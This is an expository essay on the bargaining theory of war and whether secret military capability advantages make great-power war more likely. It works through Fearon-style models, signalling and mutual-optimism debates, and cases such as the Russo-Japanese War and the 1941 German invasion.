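# Whether secret capability advantages make great-power war more or less likely

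## Why states fight when a deal would cost less, and where secret strength comes in

A secret capability advantage is a real advantage in military power, or in technology that yields it, that a rival state does not know about or badly underestimates. It may be a new weapon, a method of fighting or the ability to read the rival's codes. An unseen lead in artificial intelligence could also provide one. Such advantages could make war between great powers, the few states with the strongest armed forces, more or less likely. A rival that cannot see the other side's strength may refuse terms it ought to accept, but if it could see that strength growing, it might attack while it still had a chance of winning.

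Most scholars who work on such questions start from the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) contrasts this theory with an older view that a state fights because it wants something, such as territory, status or empire, and winning it is worth a war. On that view, finding the motive explains the war. But motives for war are common and wars are rare. A quarrel is necessary for war but not sufficient, since most pairs of states, including some with serious conflicts of interest, never fight each other.

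### The puzzle

The standard statement of the theory is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the premise that war destroys things of value. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over, and both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep the lives and money they lost. This holds even when the winner gains far more than it lost, because it still lost something. Fearon therefore thinks that showing a government expected to profit from a war does not explain the war. An explanation has to show what kept the two governments from making a deal that would have avoided these losses.

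Two easy answers to the puzzle are that leaders may be irrational and that they may gain from war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon accepted that both things happen and matter, but he set them aside to ask whether war could still occur between states whose leaders reasoned well and took all the losses into account. Nobody can judge how much irrationality contributes to war without knowing what would happen without it.

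He was also dissatisfied with the familiar answer that states fight because no world government stops them. The lack of a world government explains why a state is free to attack, but not why two states would go to war when they could settle their dispute with less loss.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p; otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured in the same units as the prize.

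War is then a gamble with a price on it. A can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A does better from peace whenever its share x is larger than p − cA. B does better from peace whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. So both sides prefer peace at any share for A that satisfies

p − cA < x < p + cB.

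This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, so it exists whenever war has any cost.

If two states are evenly matched, with p = 0.5, and war would cost each of them 0.1, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize, such as an even split. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off.

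The cost terms measure the cost of war relative to what is at stake. Two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs even if a war between them would do modest damage. When the stakes are enormous, the same amount of destruction counts as a smaller cost, and the bargaining range is narrower.

The model also assumes that leaders do not love risk, so they would take half the prize over a coin toss for all or nothing. Fearon finds this plausible for people who normally want to keep territory and office, and names Hitler as a possible exception. And the model assumes that p has a true value, even if the two governments disagree about it.

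If A becomes stronger, so that p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the costs stay the same, the range moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.7–0.9. A can demand much more than before, but the range is just as wide. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. Added strength that both sides can see therefore changes the terms of peace, but by itself gives neither a reason to fight. Secret strength is different because the rival goes on bargaining as if p were still 0.5.

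### Why a deal can still fail

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, something must stop states from reaching one. Fearon found two main obstacles. (Prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, are sometimes counted as another, but side payments can usually get round the difficulty, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such disputes are really cases of states being unable to trust each other's promises.)

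One obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. If a state's strength is private, its rival can't estimate p accurately. If its resolve is private, meaning how much it cares about the prize and how much pain it will bear for it, the rival can't accurately estimate that state's cost of war. Either can leave a government unsure where the bargaining range lies.

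Ignorance alone does not explain war, because both sides lose by fighting and so would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon stressed that states also have a motive to mislead each other. A weak state may get better terms by passing itself off as strong. A strong state may have reason to look weaker than it is, if revealing its strength would expose it to attack or spoil its own first strike. Each government knows this about the other and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

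That case concerns resolve. For strength, Lake and Wan give the example of a battle plan. If a state revealed a good plan, its rival might see that it was going to lose and concede. But the rival could also prepare for the plan, which would then be of little use. The rival also has reason to doubt any plan it is shown, since it knows that no sensible state gives away one that works. Lake and Wan add that if the two governments cannot see each other's private information, outside observers cannot either, so wars of this kind will be hard to predict.

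The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once power has shifted. This can happen even when neither government is hiding anything and both agree on p, the costs and each other's motives.

Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought the defence of Leningrad depended on them. Neither side valued the islands enough to fight a war over them alone. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the stronger position the islands gave him to demand more, and he could not credibly promise not to. Powell finds the same mechanism in a wide range of cases, where a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power would undo a bargain made before it. Fear of such a shift also motivates preventive war, in which a state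 attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger later.

A secret capability advantage is private information about strength. It can also create a commitment problem if the rival suspects that power is shifting or about to shift. A change that eases one of these obstacles to a deal may worsen the other.

Cunningham, a political scientist writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls this framework the dominant theoretical approach to how wars begin, how long they last and how they end. Lake and Wan note that it has displaced the older view in widely used textbooks. They also say that its main challenge comes from scholars who doubt that leaders are as rational as the theory requires.

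Fearon himself had a more specific doubt about hidden strength. If secret capabilities often decided the odds of victory, leaders facing a stubborn adversary should sometimes conclude that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an adversary's resolve. He allowed that limits on human reasoning might cause more disagreement about relative power than secrets do.

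Powell adds that openness may not prevent war, because better information can show a government that it is facing an adversary it would rather fight. Much about Hitler's aims was uncertain in the 1930s, and the British and French concessions of those years look like attempts to find out what would satisfy him. Yet war came as Britain grew more sure of what he wanted. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote about Hitler's designs on land in the East and said he did not "see any way of accommodating him."

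### What counts as a secret advantage

In the definition at the head of this section, the holder is the state with the secret advantage, and the rival is the state it faces. The advantage must be real, and the rival must be unaware of it or badly wrong about its size. This excludes bluffs, such as pretending to have a wonder weapon, which lead the rival to overestimate a state's strength rather than underestimate it. Being a holder is a matter of degree, since every government keeps some military secrets. The secrets that matter to the question of war are those large enough that the rival would estimate the odds of victory differently if it knew about them.

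*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) defines a clandestine capability as one that loses much or all of its effect once a rival learns how it works. The paper contrasts this with a new tank or missile, which still works after an opponent learns about it. Its examples of clandestine capabilities include alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If the North Koreans learned which weaknesses those techniques exploited, they could fix them and eliminate the advantage. A change that a rival makes to cancel a capability it has learned about is called a countermeasure.

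A hidden means of fighting also differs from hidden knowledge about the rival. A means of fighting, such as the ability to disable missiles, raises the holder's chance of winning a war. Knowledge of the rival's war plans or the positions of its ships can do that too, but other knowledge about the rival can help only in negotiations.

The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 is an example of this second use. The delegates bargained over how large a fleet of capital ships, the biggest warships, each country could keep. Shortly before, Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a codebreaking office funded by the State Department and the US Army, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code. According to a US Army history, his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, and the Americans learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The final ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States,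 Britain and Japan. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits the codebreakers with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan.

In the model, Yardley's office did not change p. It told the Americans where the bargaining range ended, so they could push close to that limit with less fear of exceeding it. A secret weapon gives the holder no such guidance, and it leaves the rival mistaken about where the range lies. Evidence about broken codes therefore does not automatically apply to hidden weapons, or vice versa.

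### What the rival knows

The rival's state of mind matters as much as the advantage itself, and three situations need to be kept apart.

- **The rival suspects nothing.** It bargains on its old estimate of the odds. The hidden strength cannot frighten it into concessions, and cannot provoke it into arming or attacking either.
- **The rival suspects something.** It has picked up hints, or reasons that a state with the holder's resources must be working on something. It has no firm estimate and must act on a spread of possibilities, some of them worse than the truth. It may spy, arm, make concessions or strike.
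- **The rival knows.** It believes that the advantage exists and has a fair idea of its size. The advantage is then no longer secret, and what remains is an ordinary imbalance of power, with whatever commitment problems come with it.

A state that announces a secret capability may leave its rival only suspecting that the capability exists, because the state has a motive to bluff. Even a rival that knows a capability exists may not know how it works, and if the capability is clandestine, that ignorance preserves the advantage.

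### Two comparisons

Whether a secret advantage makes war more likely depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a state has developed a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and has kept it secret.

One comparison is with a world in which the weapon does not exist, where p is 0.5 and both sides know it. This comparison covers every effect of acquiring an advantage and hiding it: the shift in power, the rival's mistake about that shift, and any change in what the holder dares to demand. It is the relevant comparison for a government deciding whether to begin a secret programme.

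The other comparison is with a world in which the rival knows about the weapon. Here p is 0.8 in both worlds and only the rival's knowledge differs, so the comparison isolates the effect of secrecy. This is the comparison that matters to a government that already has the weapon and must decide whether to reveal it.

Comparing a hidden lead with parity can give a different answer from comparing it with an open lead. A hidden lead might make war more likely than parity would, but less likely than an open lead would, if seeing the lead would prompt the rival to attack at once. Or an open lead might be nearly as safe as parity, because the bargaining range still exists and both sides can see where it has moved. The added danger of a hidden lead would then come from the secrecy. People arguing about secret weapons often switch between these two comparisons without noticing.

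A state with a clandestine capability may be unable to disclose its advantage without losing it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between the political gain from signalling a secret capability in peacetime and the capability's usefulness in war. If disclosure leads to an effective countermeasure, p falls from 0.8 back towards 0.5, leaving the holder in much the same position as if it had never had the weapon.

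## How an unseen advantage leads a rival to refuse terms it should accept

Suppose again that a state may have a weapon that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8, and that war would inflict a loss of 0.1 on each side. Only the state knows whether it has the weapon, so this section calls it the holder either way. Its rival believes with probability q that the holder has the weapon.

The rival makes one final offer, and the holder either accepts it or goes to war. A holder with the advantage can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the prize from fighting, so it refuses anything less. A holder without the advantage can expect 0.4.

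That leaves the rival with two offers worth considering. If it offers 0.7, the holder accepts with or without the weapon, and the rival keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.4, an ordinary holder accepts and the rival keeps 0.6, but a holder with the advantage fights, and the rival can then expect only 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. On average the low offer leaves the rival

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.6 − 0.5q.

This is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 0.6. So even a rival that thinks the advantage is slightly more likely than not to exist will make the low offer, and if the advantage is real, war follows.

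The rival is reasoning soundly when it knowingly accepts some risk of war for the chance of better terms. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), call this the risk-return trade-off. In their general formula, the threshold is the holder's hidden gain in its chance of winning, divided by that gain plus the combined costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A weapon that raised the holder's chance of winning to 0.9 would move the threshold up to about 0.67, because the rival would have to concede more in a safe offer. If war cost each side 0.2, the threshold would drop to about 0.43, an effect that matters for nuclear powers.

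When the gamble fails, the rival bears the whole loss. The holder can expect 0.7 from the war, the same as it would have received from the safe offer, while the rival ends up with 0.1 instead of 0.3.

### When the holder makes the demand

The holder now makes the final demand. A rival that was sure of the advantage would expect 0.1 from war and give up as much as 0.9 to avoid it. A rival that was sure the holder was ordinary would expect 0.4 and give up no more than 0.6. So a holder with the advantage asks for 0.9, and an ordinary one asks for 0.6.

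But a state of ordinary strength could bluff by demanding 0.9 too. If the rival accepts that demand with probability a, and refusal means war, the bluff is worth 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a) on average, while an honest demand brings a certain 0.6. The bluff is no better than honesty only when a is 0.4 or less, so the rival must refuse the high demand at least 60% of the time to deter bluffing. A state that really is stronger therefore faces at least a 60% chance of war when it makes the same demand.

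If only states with the secret advantage demand 0.9, the rival knows from the demand that it faces one. It can still refuse, because accepting and fighting are each worth 0.1 to it. If it always accepted, ordinary states would demand 0.9 too, so the demand is believable only if the rival sometimes refuses and war follows.

Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, shows that a strong holder cannot do better than this when q is below 0.6, even if it can choose the rules of the negotiation. Once q reaches 0.6, strong and ordinary holders both do best by making the same intermediate demand, which is 0.6 + 0.3q in the example. The rival accepts because the terms are fair on average. At q = 0.8 the demand is 0.84, and an ordinary holder gets much more than it would if the rival knew it lacked the weapon.

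The risk of war therefore depends on who sets the terms:

| Rival's belief that the advantage exists (q) | Risk of war if the rival makes the offer | Risk of war if the holder makes the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the rival's belief is accurate, and they include cases in which the supposed holder has no advantage and peace follows. For a state that does have the advantage, the risk of war below the threshold is 100% when the rival makes the offer and 60% when the holder makes the demand. If the rival has never imagined such a weapon, q is zero, and the rival will take a demand for 0.9 as a bluff or a mistake and always refuse it.

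In the simplest version of the game, an ordinary holder may also sometimes bluff, which can add to the risk of war. Leventoğlu finds that this does not happen when the holder chooses the rules to suit itself.

### What disclosure would change

Credible disclosure means showing strength in a way that a weaker state could not imitate. If the holder could do this and the weapon still worked afterwards, both sides would see that the bargaining range ran from 0.7 to 0.9. They would avoid war whether the rival offered 0.7 or the holder demanded 0.9.

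Parity would also bring peace, so in this example a hidden lead is more dangerous than either parity or an open lead. But the example leaves out any attack or countermeasure that an open lead might provoke.

Disclosure raises the holder's expected result from 0.78 to 0.9 when the holder makes the demand. If the rival makes the offer instead, the holder gets 0.7 whether or not it discloses, which is one of several reasons to stay silent.

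### The disagreement test

A simpler test asks only how far apart the two governments' estimates are. Let the holder put its own chance of winning at h, and let the rival put the holder's chance at r. The holder wants at least h minus its cost of war, and the rival will concede at most r plus its own cost. No settlement looks acceptable to both when

h − r > combined costs of war.

If the rival suspects nothing, the holder puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and the rival puts it at 0.5. That gap of 0.3 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so the holder insists on 0.7 of the stakes while the rival will concede no more than 0.6. In an extreme version of Fearon's $100 example, both players are certain of winning, and each holds out for $80.

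The idea goes back to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Blainey blamed such disagreements largely on national moods and wishful thinking, but Fearon pointed out that private information can cause them even between governments that reason well.

Passing the test does not guarantee peace. A rival that suspects an advantage with probability q puts the holder's chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.3q on average, so the two sides' estimates differ by less than 0.2 once q passes one third. Yet the rival keeps making the low offer until q reaches 0.6. At q = 0.5, for instance, it expects 0.25 from certain war, 0.3 from the safe offer and 0.35 from the low offer. The low offer is best on average because the holder may be ordinary and accept it.

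One objection is that sensible governments should not continue to disagree so widely about how a war would go. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2020), an author's post for the American Journal of Political Science, states that a country's enthusiasm for war should dampen its enemy's. If the holder of a secret advantage is willing to fight, its rival should wonder what the holder knows. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay proved that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states if war requires both sides to prefer fighting to a negotiated settlement.

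Slantchev and Tarar reply that this condition is unrealistic, because it lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They also find that if the state content with the present division could always prevent war by reopening talks, it could stall forever, so there would be no war and no concessions. Their reply is persuasive for secret weapons, because a state that has one and expects to win does not need its rival's consent to attack.

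In the two-case example, the rival learns exactly how strong the holder is when the holder refuses the low offer. If the rival could then make another offer, it would offer 0.7. But this depends on there being only two cases. Suppose instead that the holder's chance of winning may be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, with a probability of one third for the middle value and less than 0.4 for the highest. The rival first makes an offer that only the weakest holder would accept. If the holder refuses and the rival gets one more try, it makes an offer that the middle holder would accept but the strongest would still refuse.

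### Why words do not close the gap

Telling the rival about the weapon would not persuade it. If the announcement raised the rival's offer from 0.4 to 0.7, a state without the weapon could gain 0.3 by making the same announcement, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved a general version of this: when making an announcement does not itself leave a state worse off, and the other state does not choose its demands at random, the other state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

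An announcement becomes informative if the state backs it with an action that a weaker state would not want to take. Mobilising troops can be such an action, but it may persuade the other side precisely because it raises the danger of war.

Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, is more hopeful about diplomacy. In a model similar to Fearon's, but in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding war, a larger demand makes a state look more resolved. This signalling does not depend on risking war and often makes war less likely. But the result concerns resolve, and a large demand may convince a rival that the holder of a secret weapon cares about the prize without revealing anything about the weapon.

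### Doubt about strength and doubt about costs

The calculations so far depend on the bargaining rules they assume, but a real crisis has no fixed rules. Either side may speak first, make counteroffers or bring in a mediator. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), therefore looked for "game-free" results, which hold whatever the rules are.

The analysis uses a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. The theorem concerns a hypothetical arrangement in which each state privately reports what it knows to a neutral party, which then announces war or a settlement according to a fixed formula. For any bargaining procedure, some formula of this kind produces the same outcome and gives neither state a reason to lie. So if no such formula always produces peace, no bargaining procedure does. The analysis also requires agreements to be voluntary,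 so no state has to accept terms it thinks worse than war.

If both states know the odds of victory but not each other's costs of war, an arbitrator can divide the prize according to those odds, giving each side half if they are equally likely to win. Both accept, because fighting would bring them the same share on average, minus the cost of the war. But if costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that always prevents war must give a resolute state, whose costs are low, the same expected share as an irresolute one, so a state can benefit from its resolve only by risking war.

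When one side's strength is hidden, an arbitrator does not know each side's odds of winning a war. A settlement that is certain to keep the peace has to satisfy that side even if it is as strong as it could possibly be. It must also offer the same terms if that side is weaker, because otherwise a weak state would pretend to be strong. The rival may prefer war to conceding that much. Fey and Ramsay prove that no procedure can guarantee peace if the combined costs of war fall below a critical value.

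In the worked example, the critical value is the strong holder's chance of winning minus the rival's average estimate of that chance, or 0.3 × (1 − q). With combined costs of 0.2, guaranteed peace is impossible when q is below one third, the same cut-off as in the disagreement test. At q = 0, the holder insists on 0.7 and the rival on 0.4, which together exceed the prize. A third party could still secure peace with a subsidy worth 0.1 of the prize.

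When q is above one third, an arbitrator could keep the peace by awarding the holder 0.7 in every case. But a rival that can make its own final offer has no reason to agree to arbitration, and it will risk war if q is below 0.6. Between one third and 0.6, war is avoidable and happens because the rival hopes for a better deal.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that doubt about an opponent's costs of fighting may be relatively harmless, while doubt about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. Their example of doubt about strength is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would fight but not how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A secret capability advantage creates the same kind of doubt.

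### What survives when bargaining goes on

The example assumes a single final offer, though governments seldom state their terms once and then fight. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, studied a rival that can always make a new offer after a refusal and found the same outcome. If states with the advantage expected a better offer after refusing the first, states without it would refuse too. The rival would then learn nothing from a refusal and would have no reason to improve its terms.

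They also found a common pattern across a wide range of bargaining procedures in which one side has private information and nobody acts at random. Holders above some level of strength fight, and all those below it get the same settlement. A single final offer could always produce this result, but the rival might not have chosen that offer, so the risk of war can be higher or lower than in the example. The analysis builds on Banks's *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990), which showed that a stronger holder runs at least as great a risk of war as a weaker one, whatever the rules.

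Fey and Kenkel extend the pattern to offers and counteroffers over time, but this extension does not carry over to secret weapons because it assumes that the rival knows what war would be worth to it. That assumption fits a rival that is unsure of the holder's costs, but not one facing a hidden weapon, which changes the rival's own prospects in war.

Leventoğlu and Tarar found in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) that counteroffers can lead to a peaceful agreement as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. Their model also concerns hidden costs, and it does not overturn the result that when strength is hidden and q is below one third, some risk of war remains under any rules. When q is between one third and 0.6, the risk depends heavily on the rules.

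Fey and Kenkel also looked at 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted a threat of force as an ultimatum if it came with a specific demand and a deadline. After controlling for factors such as the involvement of major powers, they found no evidence that ultimatums made war more likely. This fits their theory that states choose whichever bargaining procedure suits them and that the best procedures lead to the same result, but the support is weak because a missing correlation could have other causes. They do not claim that forcing states to bargain differently would leave the risk of war unchanged.

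Even the more general models assume that states bargain over a single prize, so a state cannot make up for a poor offer with a concession on something else. They also assume that each state acts as a unit, without generals or voters who want different things. Fey and Kenkel exclude cases in which the way states bargain changes what they can expect from war, as when the state that breaks off talks first can launch a surprise attack. This is a serious gap for secret weapons, because many of them work best by surprise.

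### Holders that want change and holders that are content

Whether a holder makes demands or faces them depends partly on what it already has. Slantchev and Tarar call a state dissatisfied if it would do better by fighting than by keeping its present share, and satisfied otherwise.

Suppose the holder now has half the prize, or 0.5. A holder without the advantage is satisfied, since it could expect only 0.4 from war. A holder with the advantage could expect 0.7, so it demands more. A rival that believes the holder has no advantage sees no reason for it to fight and will tend to dismiss its threats as bluster. But the holder can at least choose when to raise the dispute and how much to ask for.

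A state with a secret weapon may face war even if it is content with what it has. Suppose an old settlement gives it 0.75 of the prize and its rival 0.25. A rival that knew about the weapon would expect 0.1 from war and would gladly keep its share, but a rival that puts the state's chance of winning at 0.5 expects 0.4 from war and thinks it is getting too little.

In Fearon's version of the bargaining game, a state can take what it wants and leave the other to fight or accept the loss. The rival might seize enough to leave the holder of the secret advantage with a 0.4 share of what is in dispute, which a state without that advantage would tolerate. The holder fights instead, although it had made no demands. If the rival had known the true odds, both states would have been satisfied with the old settlement.

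## How often false optimism about relative strength has led to war

A government that underrates its rival may start a war that better information would have prevented. Historians have usually studied such mistakes as cases of false optimism, which means overestimating one's chances in war. Its causes include a rival's secret capability advantage, poor intelligence, contempt for foreigners and wishful thinking, and in most wars they are hard to separate.

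### Blainey, Van Evera and Johnson

Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) surveyed the international wars fought since 1700 and argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement about relative strength. His evidence was that both sides repeatedly went to war confident of winning. Fearon notes that Blainey attributed this confidence to national moods and to leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men.

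The political scientist Stephen Van Evera made the stronger claim, in his own *Causes of War* (1999), that before each major war from 1740 onwards, at least one side had been too optimistic about its relative strength. His examples include Arab governments underrating Israel before the 1948 war and Saddam Hussein misjudging American resolve over Kuwait, though Saddam's mistake was about will rather than strength.

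Mentally healthy people tend to overrate their abilities and their control over events. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson argues that evolution favoured these "positive illusions" because they strengthen resolve and help people bluff. In a later war-game experiment by Johnson and his colleagues, the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

This evidence does not show how often false optimism leads to war. Even if it preceded every major war, it may also have preceded many crises that ended peacefully, which a list of wars leaves out. Johnson partly addressed this objection by including the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis among his cases. Defeat does not prove false optimism either, since a government can correctly put its chances of winning at 40%, fight and lose.

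Nor does every war need a disagreement about strength, since misjudged resolve or a feared shift in power can be enough.

### Russia and Japan, 1904

In 1903 Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar and his advisers conceded very little. They did not want a war in Asia, which would draw resources away from more important places. But they believed Japan would not dare attack and would almost certainly lose if it did, and most European observers agreed.

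Japan's leaders were not especially confident when they decided on war with Russia on 4 February 1904. At the council that day, the chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. The navy asked for two more weeks to improve its odds at sea. Japan struck the Russian fleet at Port Arthur a few days later and won the war the following year.

If "almost certainly" meant about 90%, the Russians gave Japan a 10% chance of winning, while Japan gave itself 50%. By the disagreement test, that gap of 40 percentage points rules out a settlement unless the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 40% of the value of the stakes.

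Fearon traces much of the disagreement to Japan having information that Russia lacked. Japan's far better intelligence service showed it Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia clearly and helped it plan an effective offensive. Its leaders also knew how well their army could fight after a decade of reform, training and investment. No foreign power except Britain, Japan's recent ally, knew this nearly as well.

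Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan had reason to keep quiet about both the quality of its troops and its plan to win. The Russians would not have believed announcements about the troops, and revealing the plan would have spoiled the first strike on which Japan's chances depended. Most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done so too, so by keeping quiet Japan may have lost a settlement it wanted.

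Japanese secrecy contributed to Russia's underestimation of Japan, but contempt for the Japanese military and neglect of available information probably mattered at least as much. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians scorned the Japanese military, and suggests that this may have come from a deliberate Japanese policy of secrecy. But other Europeans, who were not the main target of that secrecy, made the same mistake. The Japanese army was also relatively untested, so outsiders would have had trouble judging it even with full access. And part of Japan's advantage was its knowledge of Russian weaknesses, which Russia could have discovered by examining its own forces.

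### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, expecting to destroy the Red Army within months. On 11 August Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that his staff had assumed there were about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. He noted that many were badly armed and led, but that whenever the Germans smashed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen.

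Soviet secrecy partly explains Germany's underestimate in 1941. Police controls made the country very hard to spy on, and the T-34 and KV tanks, which the standard German anti-tank gun could seldom stop, surprised the Germans. But many of the divisions missing from the German count did not exist in June. The Soviet government raised them after the invasion from a pool of reservists that the historians David Glantz and Jonathan House put at 14 million men with at least basic training. German planners' failure to ask how fast the Soviet Union could raise new divisions was a bigger mistake than missing existing ones.

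German leaders also had misleading evidence of Soviet weakness. Stalin had purged much of the officer corps in 1937–38, and the Red Army had then fought poorly against Finland. American army planners, who did not share Nazi beliefs about Slavs, expected the Soviet Union to hold out for only one to three months. A quick Soviet defeat was therefore a plausible forecast, but racial and political contempt led German leaders to treat it as certain.

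Some accurate information about Soviet strength was available, but Hitler discounted it. Heinz Guderian, the German tank commander, had written in a 1937 book that the Soviet Union had 10,000 tanks, which was fewer than his own information suggested. According to Guderian's memoirs, Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would not have started the war if he had believed those figures.

That remark, if Guderian reported it accurately, is strong evidence that Hitler went to war because he underrated Soviet strength. But in a secretly recorded conversation in June 1942, Hitler told the Finnish commander Mannerheim that he was amazed by the number of Soviet tanks and would have attacked even if he had known about them, though the decision would have been harder. He made both remarks after the invasion, when he had reason to excuse himself. They leave open whether accurate knowledge would have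 deterred him or persuaded him that he had to strike before the Soviet Union grew even stronger.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Most analysts expected Russia to win quickly when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities in the Correlates of War dataset, a standard source that combines measures such as population, industry and armed forces. But the attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was continuing two years later.

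Russia's war in Ukraine was not between great powers. Forecasts of how it would go were wrong largely because Ukrainians fought harder and the Russian army performed worse than expected, not because of a secret weapon. More openness from Ukraine would not have revealed the Russian army's own weaknesses.

Well-informed outsiders made the same error in all three cases, which is evidence that one government's vanity was not the only cause. Their error also suggests that an army's fighting quality, capacity to expand and will to resist are hard for outsiders to judge, even when nobody tries hard to hide them.

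### Should an enemy's readiness to fight be a warning?

Debs recalled in his post for the American Journal of Political Science that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Each side's enthusiasm should have made the other hesitate.

Fey and Ramsay show why with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee. The player with the higher number then wins 1 and the other loses 1, and in a tie neither wins or loses. If either declines to play, there is no fee and no payoff.

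A naive player would agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob will decline with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. Bob reasons the same way about her. With 4s ruled out, a 5 can at best tie, so both decline with a 5 as well. That leaves only sixes, and two sixes tie, which is not worth the fee, so neither ever plays.

The same reasoning rules out war when secret reports on troops or allies take the place of the dice. It assumes that both sides must agree to fight, so peace follows whenever one side would prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay adopt this rule to isolate optimism from other causes of war, and do not present it as a realistic description of every crisis.

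Slantchev and Tarar reject that rule and find mutual optimism in the risk-return trade-off. They call the side making the offer optimistic when it thinks its opponent is unlikely enough to be strong that a low offer is worth the risk, and they call the opponent optimistic when it really is strong. War occurs exactly when both are optimistic. They still regard war as the result of choices by both sides, one to make the low offer and the other to refuse it.

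The dispute is about what happens once one side is ready to fight. Fey and Ramsay assume the other side can call the war off, whereas Slantchev and Tarar assume it must make concessions to keep the peace. It may not realise how large those concessions need to be until it is too late.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that the theory still fails if either side can start a war, because mutual optimism is then neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, illustrate this with an example involving a hidden new weapon. Each of two countries may have poison gas and the means to deliver it, gas masks but no gas, or neither. Each country knows only its own situation, and the three are equally likely. Its chances of winning are as follows.

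| Country has | Enemy has gas | Enemy has masks only | Enemy has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Masks only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peace gives each country half the prize, and war causes each country losses worth less than one fifteenth of it. Only a country with gas attacks, although a country with either gas or masks wins about 57% of the time on average, which makes fighting look better than peace for both. A country with masks has that average only because it might face an enemy with gas, which would attack it anyway. Its own decision matters only against the other enemies, where its chances are even and war would bring losses without any expected gain.

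Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic, while a country with gas attacks an unprepared one that already thinks its prospects are poor. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of games where either side can reject the peaceful settlement, the risk of war is above zero if even one possible version of one country is optimistic. In the example, however, the peace terms are fixed, so the weaker country cannot offer the stronger one better terms to avoid war.

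A state's well-founded confidence in its secret capability advantage can therefore be enough to create a risk of war. The dice game also assumes that each player knows the other has a die, but a rival that suspects nothing has no reason to begin the chain of inferences.

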